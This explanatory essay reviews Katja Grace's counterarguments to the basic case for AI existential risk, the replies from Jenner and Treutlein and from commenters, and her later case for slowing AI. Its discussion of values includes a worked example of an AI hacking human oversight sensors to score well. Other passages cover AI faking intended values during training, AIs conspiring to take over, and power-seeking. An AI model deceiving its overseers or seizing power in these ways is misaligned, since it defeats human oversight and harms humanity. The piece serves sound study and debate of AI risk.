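# Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" and her later views

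## The argument Grace set out to test

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) is an essay by Katja Grace, who researches the likely effects of advanced artificial intelligence. Grace describes a common argument that AI poses an existential risk (x-risk), meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. She then lists the gaps she sees in it. She takes the risk seriously and has worked on it for most of her career, but she disagrees with some colleagues' confidence that disaster is nearly certain.

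Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on questions such as when AI will outperform people and whether progress will come gradually or in jumps. Some of that work is historical, such as looking into whether Eli Whitney's cotton gin was much better than earlier gins. The group is known mostly for its surveys of AI researchers. Pillay (2024), profiling Grace for TIME, described the latest as the largest of its kind, with more than 2,700 respondents. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something equally bad.

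In 2008, on Grace's first day in America, a stranger named Anna Salamon, who had agreed to look after her for a couple of days, told her to drop what she was doing and work on AI risk. Grace was not convinced and said she would think about it. She was then interested in aid to poor countries and sustainability, as she recalled on a 2023 podcast, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. She also said there that she had been trying for years, with many distractions, to get clear on what the arguments for AI risk were. Around New Year 2023, she told van der Merwe and Stafforini, who write the newsletter *Future Matters*, that she was confused about why nobody had written the case down carefully much earlier, given how much its believers valued explicit reasoning.

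### The basic case

Grace's outline comes from "countless conversations" and various reading, so it is her reconstruction and not any single author's argument. It concerns superhuman AI, by which she means systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. It has three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it tends to bring about some outcome.
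2. The outcomes those systems aim at will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they would be capable of taking control of it from humans.

She lists three reasons to believe the first step. One is economic. A person has to decide what to do with a tool at every stage, whereas a goal-directed system can take an objective and work out the stages alone, and people will pay for that. Another is that machine learning could produce a goal-directed system even if nobody was looking for one, because developers adjust a program repeatedly until it performs well, without designing or fully understanding what goes on inside.

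The remaining reason rests on coherence arguments, which start from what an agent can lose by having inconsistent preferences. Grace gives the example of a creature that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. Her example covers only the preferences, and the standard way to show what is wrong with them is through a series of trades. If the creature starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to exchange it for a pear and another penny to exchange the pear for an orange. It will swap the orange for a banana at no charge, then pay a third penny to exchange the banana for an apple. It then has an apple again but three fewer pennies, and it would make the same trades again.

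Under some further assumptions, an agent that never exposes itself to losses like these behaves as a utility maximiser. A utility function U gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is. For each action *a* open to it, the maximiser takes the utility of each outcome *o*, multiplies it by the probability that *a* leads to *o*, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

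An ideally consistent agent always chooses the option with the highest total value. If inconsistency makes goals harder to achieve, a system with some goals and some ability to change itself has a reason to move toward this ideal. The basic case therefore includes the claim that somewhat goal-directed systems may become more strongly goal-directed over time.

Grace again gives three reasons for the second step. The first is that it seems hard to find a goal that is useful to give a machine and would not be disastrous if achieved, partly because goals can compete for resources. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want if everything were a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, each person has a reason to take energy from the other.

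An agent with more resources can do everything it could do with fewer, because it can leave the surplus unused. Extra resources therefore never lower the best score it can achieve, and they often raise it. This gives agents with very different final goals a shared interest in energy, money, and control over whatever might interfere. Researchers call these shared interests convergent instrumental goals. Grace notes exceptions for utility functions that are easy to satisfy fully or that give weight only to the near future.

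The other part of the difficulty is the claim that "value is fragile", which Grace takes from a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that a description of human values with a single element missing could lead to an awful future. If the description left out boredom, for example, the future it ranked best might be one wonderful moment repeated forever. If that is right, giving a machine nearly correct values would do almost no good.

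Her second reason is that bad goals are easy to find and are profitable for a while. An AI told only to maximise a company's revenue might do so for some years before it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that openly harmed everyone else. Her third reason is that even if people agreed on a good goal, there is no known procedure for giving it to a machine. Training rewards behaviour on a limited set of examples, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour on those examples. Researchers worry that a system could understand its situation and behave as intended during training while having a different goal. Misalignment is any difference between the goals a system pursues and the goals people wanted it to have.

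The third step can happen quickly or slowly. In the fast version, a superhuman AI destroys humanity through extraordinary skill at technology and strategy. It might reach that level through an intelligence explosion, in which AI good at AI research builds better AI, which builds still better AI, and so on. How explosive this is depends on how long each round takes. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds will fit inside two years, while rounds of a year each would look like ordinary technological progress. The basic case also allows for a fast disaster without an explosion, if minds only slightly better than ours could come up with highly destructive ideas. In the slow version, nothing dramatic happens at first. AI systems gain money and influence more easily than people because they are more intelligent, and eventually they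 hold most of both.

Utility maximisation connects the first two steps of the argument. A pure maximiser has some interest in controlling nearly everything, which is why so many of its possible goals would be deadly. It is much less obvious that the goal-directedness businesses will pay for is utility maximisation, and Grace begins her list of objections with this point.

### The post and its verdict

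"Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" is dated 31 August 2022 on the AI Impacts website, although the site's archive files it under October. It was posted on 14 October to LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the debate over AI risk takes place. AI Impacts (2022) summarized it as "Sixteen weaknesses in the classic argument for AI risk." Two of the weaknesses concern the argument's first step, four the second and nine the third. The last is an objection to the argument as a whole.

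Grace calls most of her objections gaps, and for each gap she sketches what the world might look like if it mattered. For instance, she objects that "control" and "power" are vague notions. In the world she imagines for this gap, people think harder, realise that their fears were confused, and look back on AI risk as they now look back on the "population bomb". The sketches are brief and some are a little comic, but a later reader can check the objections against them.

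Grace uses "gap" for a step she does not know how to fill. She says that someone may already have filled it in writings she has not read, or that she might herself think it can be filled. The list contains arguments that occurred to her and is not a literature review. She wanted to try the arguments out on readers before writing reference pages for AI Impacts, and she said on Hear This Idea that she had still not finished those pages. By then she thought the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had laid out the case for AI risk more carefully than she had, though she felt there was "more being disagreeable to be done".

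Grace's verdict was also provisional. She guessed that enough of the uncertainties might resolve in the dangerous direction to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she did not see how anyone would come to think such a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

The most thorough reply to Grace is good evidence that she didn't pick a weak version of the argument to attack. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, published five days after the LessWrong version of her essay, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) accept her outline as roughly the case they would make themselves. But they think most of the gaps she identifies either have answers elsewhere or disappear if the argument is stated slightly differently. Their main change to the third step is to drop the question of what a somewhat superhuman AI could do. They argue instead that people will keep building more capable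 systems, which will at some point be able to overpower humanity.

### The same argument, about corporations

Grace's final objection is that the basic case proves too much. She rewrites the outline with "corporation" in place of "AI system" and finds that most of it still makes sense. Goal-directed behaviour is valuable in a corporation. Nobody knows how to make a corporation's goals match humanity's exactly, and one that pursued only revenue could prosper for years before doing blatant harm. Corporations also outperform individuals at many tasks; as Grace said on the podcast, a company can find its best employee for a task and use them. A couple of parts do not apply, such as the reasons that depend on machine learning, but she does not think they are essential. The third step then implies that corporations will take control of the future from us. Corporations do cause real problems, but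 few people consider these an existential threat, so the argument must be wrong or incomplete.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had already discussed the comparison between AGI and corporations in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. He notes that people who accept it draw different lessons from it, mostly along political lines. Some conclude that corporations need far tighter control. Grace uses the comparison more narrowly, to test whether the argument's premises are enough to establish its conclusion.

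Jenner and Treutlein answer that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Each consists of a fairly small number of people who only partly share its aims and lose much of their effort to poor coordination. A group of humans therefore cannot scale up its abilities as far as AI systems can.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses the same difference in more detail. A corporation is strongly superhuman at work that divides well among many people. No single engineer at Boeing, for example, could design an airliner as good as the company's. Other work, such as playing Go, does not divide. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have fielded its strongest player, but it would not have played far above that person's level. A company also cannot think faster than its staff, and it can do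 almost nothing to improve their brains. It operates under governments and among rivals of its own size, and its directors would object to any plan that killed everyone, including them. An AI, by contrast, could run faster on better hardware, rewrite its own algorithms, and add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

Some of these contrasts are better supported than others. Software copies easily and can run faster than any human organization can work. But it is conjecture that copies of a powerful AI would cooperate perfectly, and any estimate of how much an AI would gain by improving itself is also conjecture. In Arbital's account, the AI's lead over its rivals depends on that gain. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* takes a middle position. Among the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories, it places corporations closest to "collective superintelligence", though Bostrom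 reserves that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

Corporations may also be the wrong organisations to look at. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the largest risks should come from the most powerful organisations, and that the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them many times. Some have seized great power and brought disaster on large numbers of people, though none has ever ruled everyone. The post leaves open whether this record supports the argument for AI risk or undermines it. It also points out that governments would not let a company keep nuclear weapons. This weakens Grace's comparison, because the mild record of corporations may be partly due to the stronger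 organisations above them, and would then be poor evidence about AI systems with nothing stronger above them.

Grace anticipated replies of this kind. She writes in the post that one might excuse corporations because they consist of humans who can rein them in, or because they are not smart enough or not coherent enough, but that the original argument then has to include these conditions so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. She seems to be right on this narrow point. Jenner and Treutlein give a good reason to fear AI more than companies, which is that the abilities of AI systems will keep growing past the limits that hold human organisations back, but Grace's three-step outline does not contain that premise. With the premise added, the comparison with corporations no longer refutes the argument, but anyone making the argument has to defend a claim about how far and how fast those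 abilities will grow.

Grace later described the objection in similar terms. She told van der Merwe and Stafforini that it shows the case as laid out is insufficient, not that bad things won't happen. In her view, people already live among superhuman, misaligned agents without especially terrible results, so the question is how powerful the new ones will be. She found it plausible that they would be powerful enough to pose an existential risk. On the podcast she also considered the gloomier possibility that corporations are taking over the world and destroying humanity, but very slowly. In that case, AI would greatly increase the amount of thinking they could put into it.

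## October 2022: her objections about goals, values and power, and the replies

### Goals

A thermostat tends to keep a room at 68 degrees, so in a loose sense it has a goal. Grace imagines improving one in steps. First it gets a better algorithm for adjusting the heat, then control of the windows. After much more work, it takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, which might include upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. By then it is nearly a utility maximiser.

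No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because always finding the best action takes more computation than anything could perform. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes toward a goal but falls short of maximising, and she includes people. She says humans may not be very close to perfect maximisers, but they are already similar enough to be alarming. She also doubts that systems fall along a single range, since how consistently a system ranks its options may have little to do with how inclined it is to rewrite itself.

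Her objection concerns what she calls weak pseudo-agents, which reliably promote an outcome but do not look for new routes to it or try to become more consistent. Her example is a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough of these rules, it could tidy a house, but it would not think up a strange new way to do so, and it might fail in unfamiliar surroundings. It would also not tend to become more consistent, unless some of its reflexes happened to act on its own thinking.

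Buyers may prefer machines like this. A maximiser would do more of the planning for them, but if maximisers are as hard to handle as the basic case assumes, they will cause small, unwelcome surprises well before they cause a disaster. Grace expects the market to favour the level of agency that gets users much of what they want without side effects that make the machine not worth using. As minor evidence, she observes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. The level the market favours is probably still higher than would be best for society, since some side effects fall on other people.

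A host of Hear This Idea suggested to her that systems with long-run goals should eventually win out because they try to last. She agreed this effect exists but said other effects could be stronger. For example, animals with long-term goals may be more likely to survive, but people also breed cows for their taste, and cows do not have very long-term goals.

Grace accepts that coherence arguments point toward utility maximisation in particular, but she is not sure that a system trying to become more coherent will succeed. She returns to the creature whose preferences among fruit run in a circle. Suppose it notices that it treats oranges sometimes as better than pears and sometimes as worse, and decides to lower oranges to the level of pears. It now ranks apples above bananas, bananas above oranges, oranges level with pears, and pears still above apples. If it starts with an apple, it will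 pay a penny for a pear, swap the pear for an orange at no charge, pay a penny for a banana, and pay a penny for an apple. It still loses money, three pennies on every round. Grace guesses that useless repairs are rarer than useful ones, but she says she doesn't know.

She adds that every pressure toward goal-directedness has some finite strength, and that a system becomes dangerous at some level of goal-directedness. The basic case specifies neither the strength of these pressures nor that level, so it cannot show that the pressures will lead to disaster within any particular time.

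Jenner and Treutlein answer by defining goal-directedness by behaviour, without mentioning utility maximisation. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective. A program that only suggests plans forms a goal-directed system together with the people who carry them out. On this definition, the danger depends on how difficult the objective is. A car can drive itself from one place to another without threatening anyone. But if humanity currently cannot achieve something, any system that reliably achieves it must "almost tautologically" find a new route. They argue that most of those routes will include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

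They expect people to want such things from AI. Some objectives are hard in themselves, such as preventing all diseases, and others become hard through competition. An AI that is extremely good at placing advertisements might win an election without being dangerous, but if the other party has one too, winning requires something stronger. They agree with Grace that people will mostly not build systems they know will lead to bad outcomes. But people might build such systems unknowingly, because the world could get worse in ways they don't notice, or because safety techniques could work up to some level of AI ability and then suddenly fail.

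This is a good answer to the reflex machine, which could not be relied on to cure diseases that nobody knows how to cure. It is close to a tautology that such a cure requires a new route, but the claim that most routes to difficult objectives involve gaining resources or manipulating people needs its own support. Proving an unsolved conjecture also requires a new route, for example, but need not involve money or deceit. Jenner and Treutlein point out that training AI systems routinely produces unintended side effects, and they expect these to become more dangerous as abilities grow. Their expectation seems plausible, but it is an extrapolation.

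Other readers raised different objections to the weak pseudo-agent. One thought it a fair picture of the first advanced systems but not of a superintelligence, which would have rewritten itself many times and stopped only when it saw nothing left to repair. By then it would look coherent to us too. This reader conceded that if pseudo-agents instead built other pseudo-agents in a large economy, trust and reliability might shape them more than coherence would. Another reader pointed out that as more groups build advanced AI, it becomes more likely that one of them will build a system that does want to control everything. The question is then whether the more modest systems could stop it.

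### Values

When van der Merwe and Stafforini asked Grace whether any of the gaps were especially important to her assessment, she chose the question of how close AI would get to human values if people tried to give it them. On Hear This Idea, she said this was the part of the argument where she felt most hopeful.

Grace argues that different people would probably still have somewhat different values after thinking for as long as they liked, and that even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the thinking went. "Human values" therefore describes a region rather than a point, and a future run by an AI with values inside that region would be no worse, on average, than one run by some other human. She also describes a larger region of values that incentives can keep in check. Particularly evil people, for example, mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because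 it is not in their interest. She expects this region to be smaller for more capable creatures, but not to disappear. Proving that nobody can align AI perfectly is therefore not enough to establish doom, and nobody knows how closely an AI's values would need to match human values to avoid it.

She then suggests that training might get quite close. People also learn many of their values from examples, so a trained system's errors could be about as large as the differences between people, and more data would shrink them. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile by imagining it with one component, such as boredom, removed entirely. She replies that one could likewise call faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong, but image generators don't leave out noses. Almost none of the faces on a website of computer-generated portraits looked odd to her, although she once saw one made of neon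 green goo. She thinks people forget boredom when they try to write human values down, much as a child drawing a face from memory forgets the nose. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009. When the podcast hosts brought up the genie who grants a wish too literally, she replied that modern AI is more like a genie who has watched you have a good trip to the café many times and does the same again.

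She also finds it hard to describe a utility function that is very close to a human one but still disastrous. Perhaps the AI would value satisfaction slightly more, relative to joy, than it should. Or it might see how little people do, conclude that they want everything to stay mostly the same, and crush attempts to improve things.

Even an AI with bad values may have little reason to seize the world if it cares mostly about the near future. Someone trying to win a timed chess game, for example, should not spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so Grace thinks demand for machines with very long-term goals might be limited.

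Jenner and Treutlein agree that some small errors are harmless, and they state the mathematical reason in a sentence. It is worth working through. Let U(*s*) be the true value of an outcome *s*, and V(*s*) the score that the AI has learned to give it. Suppose the two never differ by more than *e* for any outcome. The AI picks the outcome with the highest learned score, while the truly best outcome may be a different one. Then:

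U(best) ≤ V(best) + *e* ≤ V(chosen) + *e* ≤ U(chosen) + 2*e*

The first step holds because the learned score of the best outcome is at most *e* too low. The second holds because the AI chose the outcome with the highest learned score, and the third because that score is at most *e* too high. The AI's choice is therefore at most 2*e* worse than the best outcome.

If the AI's scores are off by at most *e* = 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the outcome it picks is at most 4 points worse than the best one, which few people would call a catastrophe. The loss is exactly 4 if, for example, the best outcome is worth 90, another is worth 86, and the AI scores both at 88 and picks the worse one.

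In one further outcome, the AI has hacked all the sensors and cameras that people use to check on it. Everything looks perfect to them, so the learned score is 100, but the true value is 0. Every other score is still within 2 points of the truth, and none of those outcomes is worth more than 90, so none can have a learned score above 92. The AI therefore chooses the hacked sensors and loses 90 points of true value. The largest error is now 100, so the bound is 200, which is useless on a scale that only goes up to 100. Even if there were a million outcomes, so that the average error was barely above 2, the AI would still choose the bad one, because it picks the outcome with the highest score.

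Jenner and Treutlein think real errors will be like the hacked sensors. They say the differences in human values that Grace cites are of the harmless kind, since presumably everyone would object to the hacked sensors if they knew about them. More human judgements would not fix the problem, because people who see only the false readings will approve of what they see. Training then selects what looks good to people over what is good. The AI might know that people would not want the result, but this won't help unless somebody finds a way to make it act on that knowledge.

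Their answer about faces is similar. A generator that produces convincing faces has learned to produce more examples of what was in its training data. There are no examples to copy for results better than any human has achieved, and the obvious method for getting them is to search for whatever scores highest. Some image generators are trained alongside a second network that scores whether a picture looks like a real face. Jenner and Treutlein note that the image with the highest score from such a network is not a face.

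In the comments under Grace's post, one reader pointed out that the most probable setting of a face generator gives a normal face. Another replied that if you want a really good essay, you care about the one that scores highest for quality, not the most typical one. A third questioned whether agents would search this way, since people do not look for the friend who would most strongly trigger whatever in their brain recognises potential friends.

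Asked about this on Hear This Idea, Grace said she was somewhat confused by it. She said that if the highest-scoring image looks nothing like what you wanted and another image does, you will presumably use the other one. She accepted that it would be concerning if a system escaped human control and then began to maximise. Her reply is sound as long as people can recognise a bad result. Everyone can tell whether a picture looks like a face, but people are much worse at judging whether a complicated plan will leave the world better off, and the hacked sensors exploit that weakness. One bad face in a million also does no damage, and developers can correct the generator afterwards, but they may not get the chance to correct a very powerful AI.

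The basic case also includes the worry that a system might only pretend to have the intended values during training. Grace concedes in the post that its real values could then be almost anything. Jenner and Treutlein note that she offers no argument against this possibility, and they expect it to be a serious problem without specific countermeasures. On the podcast, Grace did raise some doubts, starting with the fact that training changes a system's internal settings whether or not it behaves well. A system that wanted to protect its goals would therefore need to know which changes would preserve them. The language models of 2023 also reasoned better when prompted to reason aloud, which suggested to her that it would be hard for them to maintain a separate, hidden line of thought. She said she did not know the details well enough to comment with much authority.

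On short-term goals, Jenner and Treutlein say that people have some aims that stretch over a century and would build AI to pursue them. Their more important point is that shorter-term goals can also be dangerous. If an AI could take over the world within a year (they think it would need less time), taking over could be the natural way to achieve a goal for the next few years. So the safety of short-term goals depends on how easily AI could gain power.

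### Power and speed

Grace disputes a claim often made in introductions to AI risk, that humans rule over other animals because they are more intelligent, and that something more intelligent still would rule over humans. She thinks this gets the source of human power wrong. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes this to knowledge that other people discovered and passed on, and to banks, messaging and other things that let huge numbers of people work together. Being brilliant gives a much smaller advantage than this within one society, and modern geniuses live more or less like everybody else.

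So we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any human to invent better technology than a whole society does. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician. An AI like this would do better to sell its work than to build up private knowledge, and the money would probably go to its owners. It might also lack legal rights, positions and allies. Grace does not think all of these points reduce the danger. Her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating, so the correction may change the conclusion very little.

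More generally, she doubts that intelligence outweighs other advantages. She points out that elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and quotes figures suggesting that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. One might answer that humans are too similar in ability for such comparisons to be informative. Grace replies that in chess, the ratings gap between the best and worst players is large even compared with the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random. A commenter objected that chess ratings depend heavily on practice, and cited a paper in which most measures of cognitive ability correlated at only about 0.24 with chess performance. The objection is fair, because large differences in skill at one game are weak evidence about differences in general intelligence.

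Three of her other objections would reduce AI's advantage over humans. Employers may avoid systems whose values they cannot check, even when those systems do the work well. Some tasks leave little room to improve on humans, because people are already near the limit, as in noughts and crosses, or because the limit is low for everyone, as may be true of long-range weather forecasts. AI should also be compared with humans who have AI tools. These humans may be nearly as good as an independent AI at large, important tasks where using a slightly clumsy tool adds little time.

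Grace also argues that an agent can have some interest in more power without finding it worthwhile to take over. She wants romance, for example, and controlling the universe would help a little if it took no effort or resources, but it is "super duper duper expensive and hard". She considers the idea laughable for nearly every human goal. Takeover is probably easier for AI, she says, but the basic case requires it to be so much easier that it becomes the best plan for most goals, and nobody has shown how much easier it is.

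The argument about speed also lacks numbers. Technology already helps people make better technology, but this feedback loop has not produced an explosion. A second argument for sudden progress is that human brains differ only a little from those of other apes, yet humans can do far more. Grace answers that some of those differences may have helped with communication. If so, they would not show that small improvements make a mind vastly more intelligent. She told van der Merwe and Stafforini that people around her tend to expect an effect to be "either infinitely intense or zero".

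Jenner and Treutlein do not address these objections one by one. They argue that people will keep building stronger systems until some can overpower humanity, so whether the first somewhat superhuman AI could do so matters little to their argument. It requires only that AI can far surpass people at some valuable tasks and that there is enough room for improvement at takeover itself.

A commenter on their reply objected that although there may well be an AI strong enough to take over the world of 2022, the world will have changed by then. People will get better at controlling AI and may have other AI systems to help them, so the threshold for takeover will rise too. The commenter compared this with soldiers. A soldier with a sword is a little stronger than a civilian, and guns, cannons and missiles have since made soldiers stronger. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers,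 and a far smaller modern force could probably defeat the same empire. Yet no single soldier today could take over even a small city, and many coups fail because they require many people to cooperate in secret. On this view, the risk of takeover depends largely on whether AI systems would conspire with one another.

One of the two authors agreed that they had not dealt with this well and gave two other reasons for concern. If progress is very fast, society will have no time to adapt its defences. If it is slow, AI systems might obey the law and kill nobody while people gradually lose the ability to get what they want, even though they still own the economy on paper. The commenter was not sure that this would be worse than life today, since people already deal with companies and states that can outwit them and are much better off than in the Stone Age. But both agreed that humanity could lose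 a great deal of its potential this way.

Another commenter thought that Jenner and Treutlein had answered the wrong claim, because their reply mostly attacks the idea that AI will never become dangerously capable, while Grace's objections make a good case that things go fine if progress is slow. One of the pair had not read Grace as arguing this, and saw no argument in her post that slow progress would keep people safe. Grace does say that a long period with only a little advanced AI would improve humanity's prospects, but she spends far more effort on why progress might be slow than on why people would use the time well.

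The same commenter pointed out that humanity does not have to reach perfect safety, as long as the risk falls quickly. For example, if the chance of catastrophe were 1% in the first decade and halved in each decade after that, the total would stay below 2% however long people survived. The author accepted this as a weakness in the reply.

### What remained undecided

Both sides gave few numbers to support their arguments. Grace told van der Merwe and Stafforini that almost every part of the argument needs to be more quantitative, including the strength of the pressures toward agency. Jenner and Treutlein believe that preventing everyone else from building a world-destroying AI is so difficult that any system able to do it would be dangerous by default. They admit that this belief rests on "fuzzy intuitions" and call it a possible crux. They also think it is easier for an AI to take over the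 world than to ensure that no other AI ever does, but they wanted to hear clever ways to use systems too weak to be dangerous.

They say another potentially important crux is how long trial and error will keep working. Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. If they can keep doing this until AI systems can take over alignment research, many of the problems above may be solvable. Jenner and Treutlein think it quite likely that trial and error will fail before then. The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* mentions two widely discussed reasons why it might. AI abilities could jump so suddenly that the first design has to be right, or a system could behave well to deceive its makers, so that testing reveals no problems.

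Grace's doubts about fast feedback loops are much more relevant to the first reason than to the second. One commenter on the reply expected deception by default, and so thought slow progress would help little unless researchers learned to detect deception by looking inside the systems. Another was fairly sceptical that the change would come within six months but feared that society might not adapt even with years of clear warning.

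Handing alignment research over to AI has its own risks. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a later essay, concludes that there is "a real shot" at doing it safely, though failure is also plausible. The essay is mainly about AI that does this research at least as well as the best human experts. If the research needs AI that good, trial and error has to keep working until systems are about as capable as the people checking them.

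## December 2022 onward: her case for slowing down AI

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people worried about extinction should consider deliberately slowing AI development. If making AI safe takes trial and error, slowing down would give people more time for it. She published the essay on 22 December, ten weeks after her list of counterarguments appeared on LessWrong.

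### What she meant by slowing down

Grace counts three kinds of change as slowing down dangerous AI. Progress in general could slow, for example if funding fell. Researchers could shift away from work that leads more directly to danger. Or they could halt a category of work until they were confident it was safe, which for some systems might mean forever. She acknowledges that people already discussed versions of these under other names, and that many tried not to speed AI up, but she found no one openly trying to slow it down now.

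She suspected that the phrase made people think of terrorism or an implausible global agreement. Most of her own suggestions are more ordinary, such as persuading funders and chip makers to stop advancing AI, producing convincing demonstrations of the danger, and limiting the supply of computing power. She also suggests that journals could certify a result without releasing the details. The physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged something similar in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

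Grace opens with a mock conversation about why slowing down AI had received so little attention. In it, people spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness and give up because it is too hard. When someone suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that coordinating so many people would be delusional. Grace thinks both plans should be held to the same standard of ambition. She also suspects that people neglect slowing down for less respectable reasons, such as hoping AI will arrive in time to save their own lives, loving the intellectual project, and disliking conflict. She sees the same all-or-nothing thinking here as in arguments about the speed of AI progress, with people treating a temporary delay as no delay at all.

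A person can want to delay AI without thinking doom is nearly certain, as Grace did. Delay would give only a few more years of life to someone sure that AI would kill everyone whatever people did, but someone less sure could gain much more, because the extra years might decide the outcome. Grace lists what even a year or two could bring: more safety research, changes in relations between countries, and shifts in public opinion as quick as those of February 2020. But doubt about doom also makes delay more harmful, since people may die of diseases that a safe AI would have cured. Grace answers that narrower systems could still do a lot for medicine, though she notes that others disagree.

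Grace concludes that she could "go either way" on whether any particular near-term measure to slow AI is a good idea. Her tentative guess is yes, but her main point is that people should think about it.

### Restraint and coordination

Grace thinks a valuable technology won't necessarily get built, because economic forces are weaker than many people believe. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed what mould does to bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. She also lists technologies that people have deliberately held back on, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and new recreational drugs. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

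The vaccine example shows that officials can delay something very valuable, but not that they delay the right things. When a host of Hear This Idea asked Grace whether anyone had ever slowed down something really dangerous, she gave the example of recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Some scientists were putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and spreads between people. Others realised that this might start a global disaster and called for a moratorium, which held even though many colleagues opposed it. Participants at a conference at Asilomar in California then sorted experiments into classes, set precautions for each and banned the most dangerous.

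The parallel is partly a good one, because the scientists stopped before anyone had been hurt and while the size of the danger was unknown. Grace isn't sure how dangerous the experiments were. But a small field with little money at stake is easier to stop than a large industry, and she said on the podcast that slowing things down is probably much easier before particular people stand to make "piles of money next year".

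Genetic engineering of humans is a better test of whether rival countries can hold back. In the essay, Grace points out that countries barely pursue it, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. A scientist in China who edited embryos' genes went to prison. However, a country that engineered its children would wait decades for any advantage, while an AI company can sell a better model next year. One LessWrong commenter raised the more worrying case of nuclear technology, where people held back power much more than weapons. If AI follows that pattern, societies might give up many of its benefits and still build the military systems.

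Grace answers the charge of Luddism by saying that opposing a technology likely to destroy the world is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. This is fair if the danger is as great as she supposes, but many who make the charge doubt that it is.

She also thinks people imagine coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that everyone has a reason to break. She gives examples of coordination that needs no treaty. People everywhere avoid eating sand because they know it is bad to eat, and almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among those who find them more beautiful, because it would be odd. If advanced AI would be bad for whoever built it, spreading good information might be most of what is needed to stop people from building it. Separate governments might also pass similar laws because they have similar interests.

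A reader replied that people face a long series of choices about whether to build an AI that is 1% better than the last, rather than a single choice about whether to build a deadly one. Most of these choices turn out well, but nobody knows which step is the fatal one, and a single laboratory that thinks the next step is safe can take it. This is a serious problem for the comparison with sand, because good information would have to include roughly where the danger begins, and people disagree about that far more than they do about sand.

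### Whether AI is an arms race

The most common reason for dismissing a slowdown is that someone less careful would get there first. Grace answers with three simple games, in which two players each decide whether to build. In the first, an ordinary arms race, building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In the second, the "suicide race", any building at all destroys everything, so both players lose ten units, and builders still pay their one. In the third, the destruction happens only half the time, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply. Her rules give one player these average payoffs:

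| | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of destruction | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, building is the better choice whether your rival holds back (9 against 0) or builds (−1 against −10). In the suicide race, not building is always better. With a 50% chance of destruction, the best choice is to do what your rival does, since holding back is better if they hold back (0 against −1) and building is better if they build (−6 against −10).

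Under the same rules, the kind of game depends on *p*, the chance that building destroys everything. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is better than nothing only if *p* is below 45%. If your rival is building anyway, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p*, which beats −10 only if *p* is below 90%. So building is always the better choice below 45%, not building is always better above 90%, and in between it is best to copy the other player. Grace stresses that she made the payoffs up, so these percentages are not estimates for the real world. But the example shows that two rivals can both be safer holding back, and both be willing to, if each trusts the other to do the same.

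She then has an imaginary friend object that racing is worthwhile even if the chance of surviving is slim, because the whole future is at stake and a rival might use advanced AI to make foolish values permanent.

An example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that a win for your side is worth 1, a win for your rival 0.4, and a catastrophe 0. If you hold back, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and if none happens you have a 50% chance of winning. Holding back is then worth:

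0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.56

Racing raises your chance of winning to 70% if there is no catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is now *c*, racing is worth:

(1 − *c*) × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.82 × (1 − *c*)
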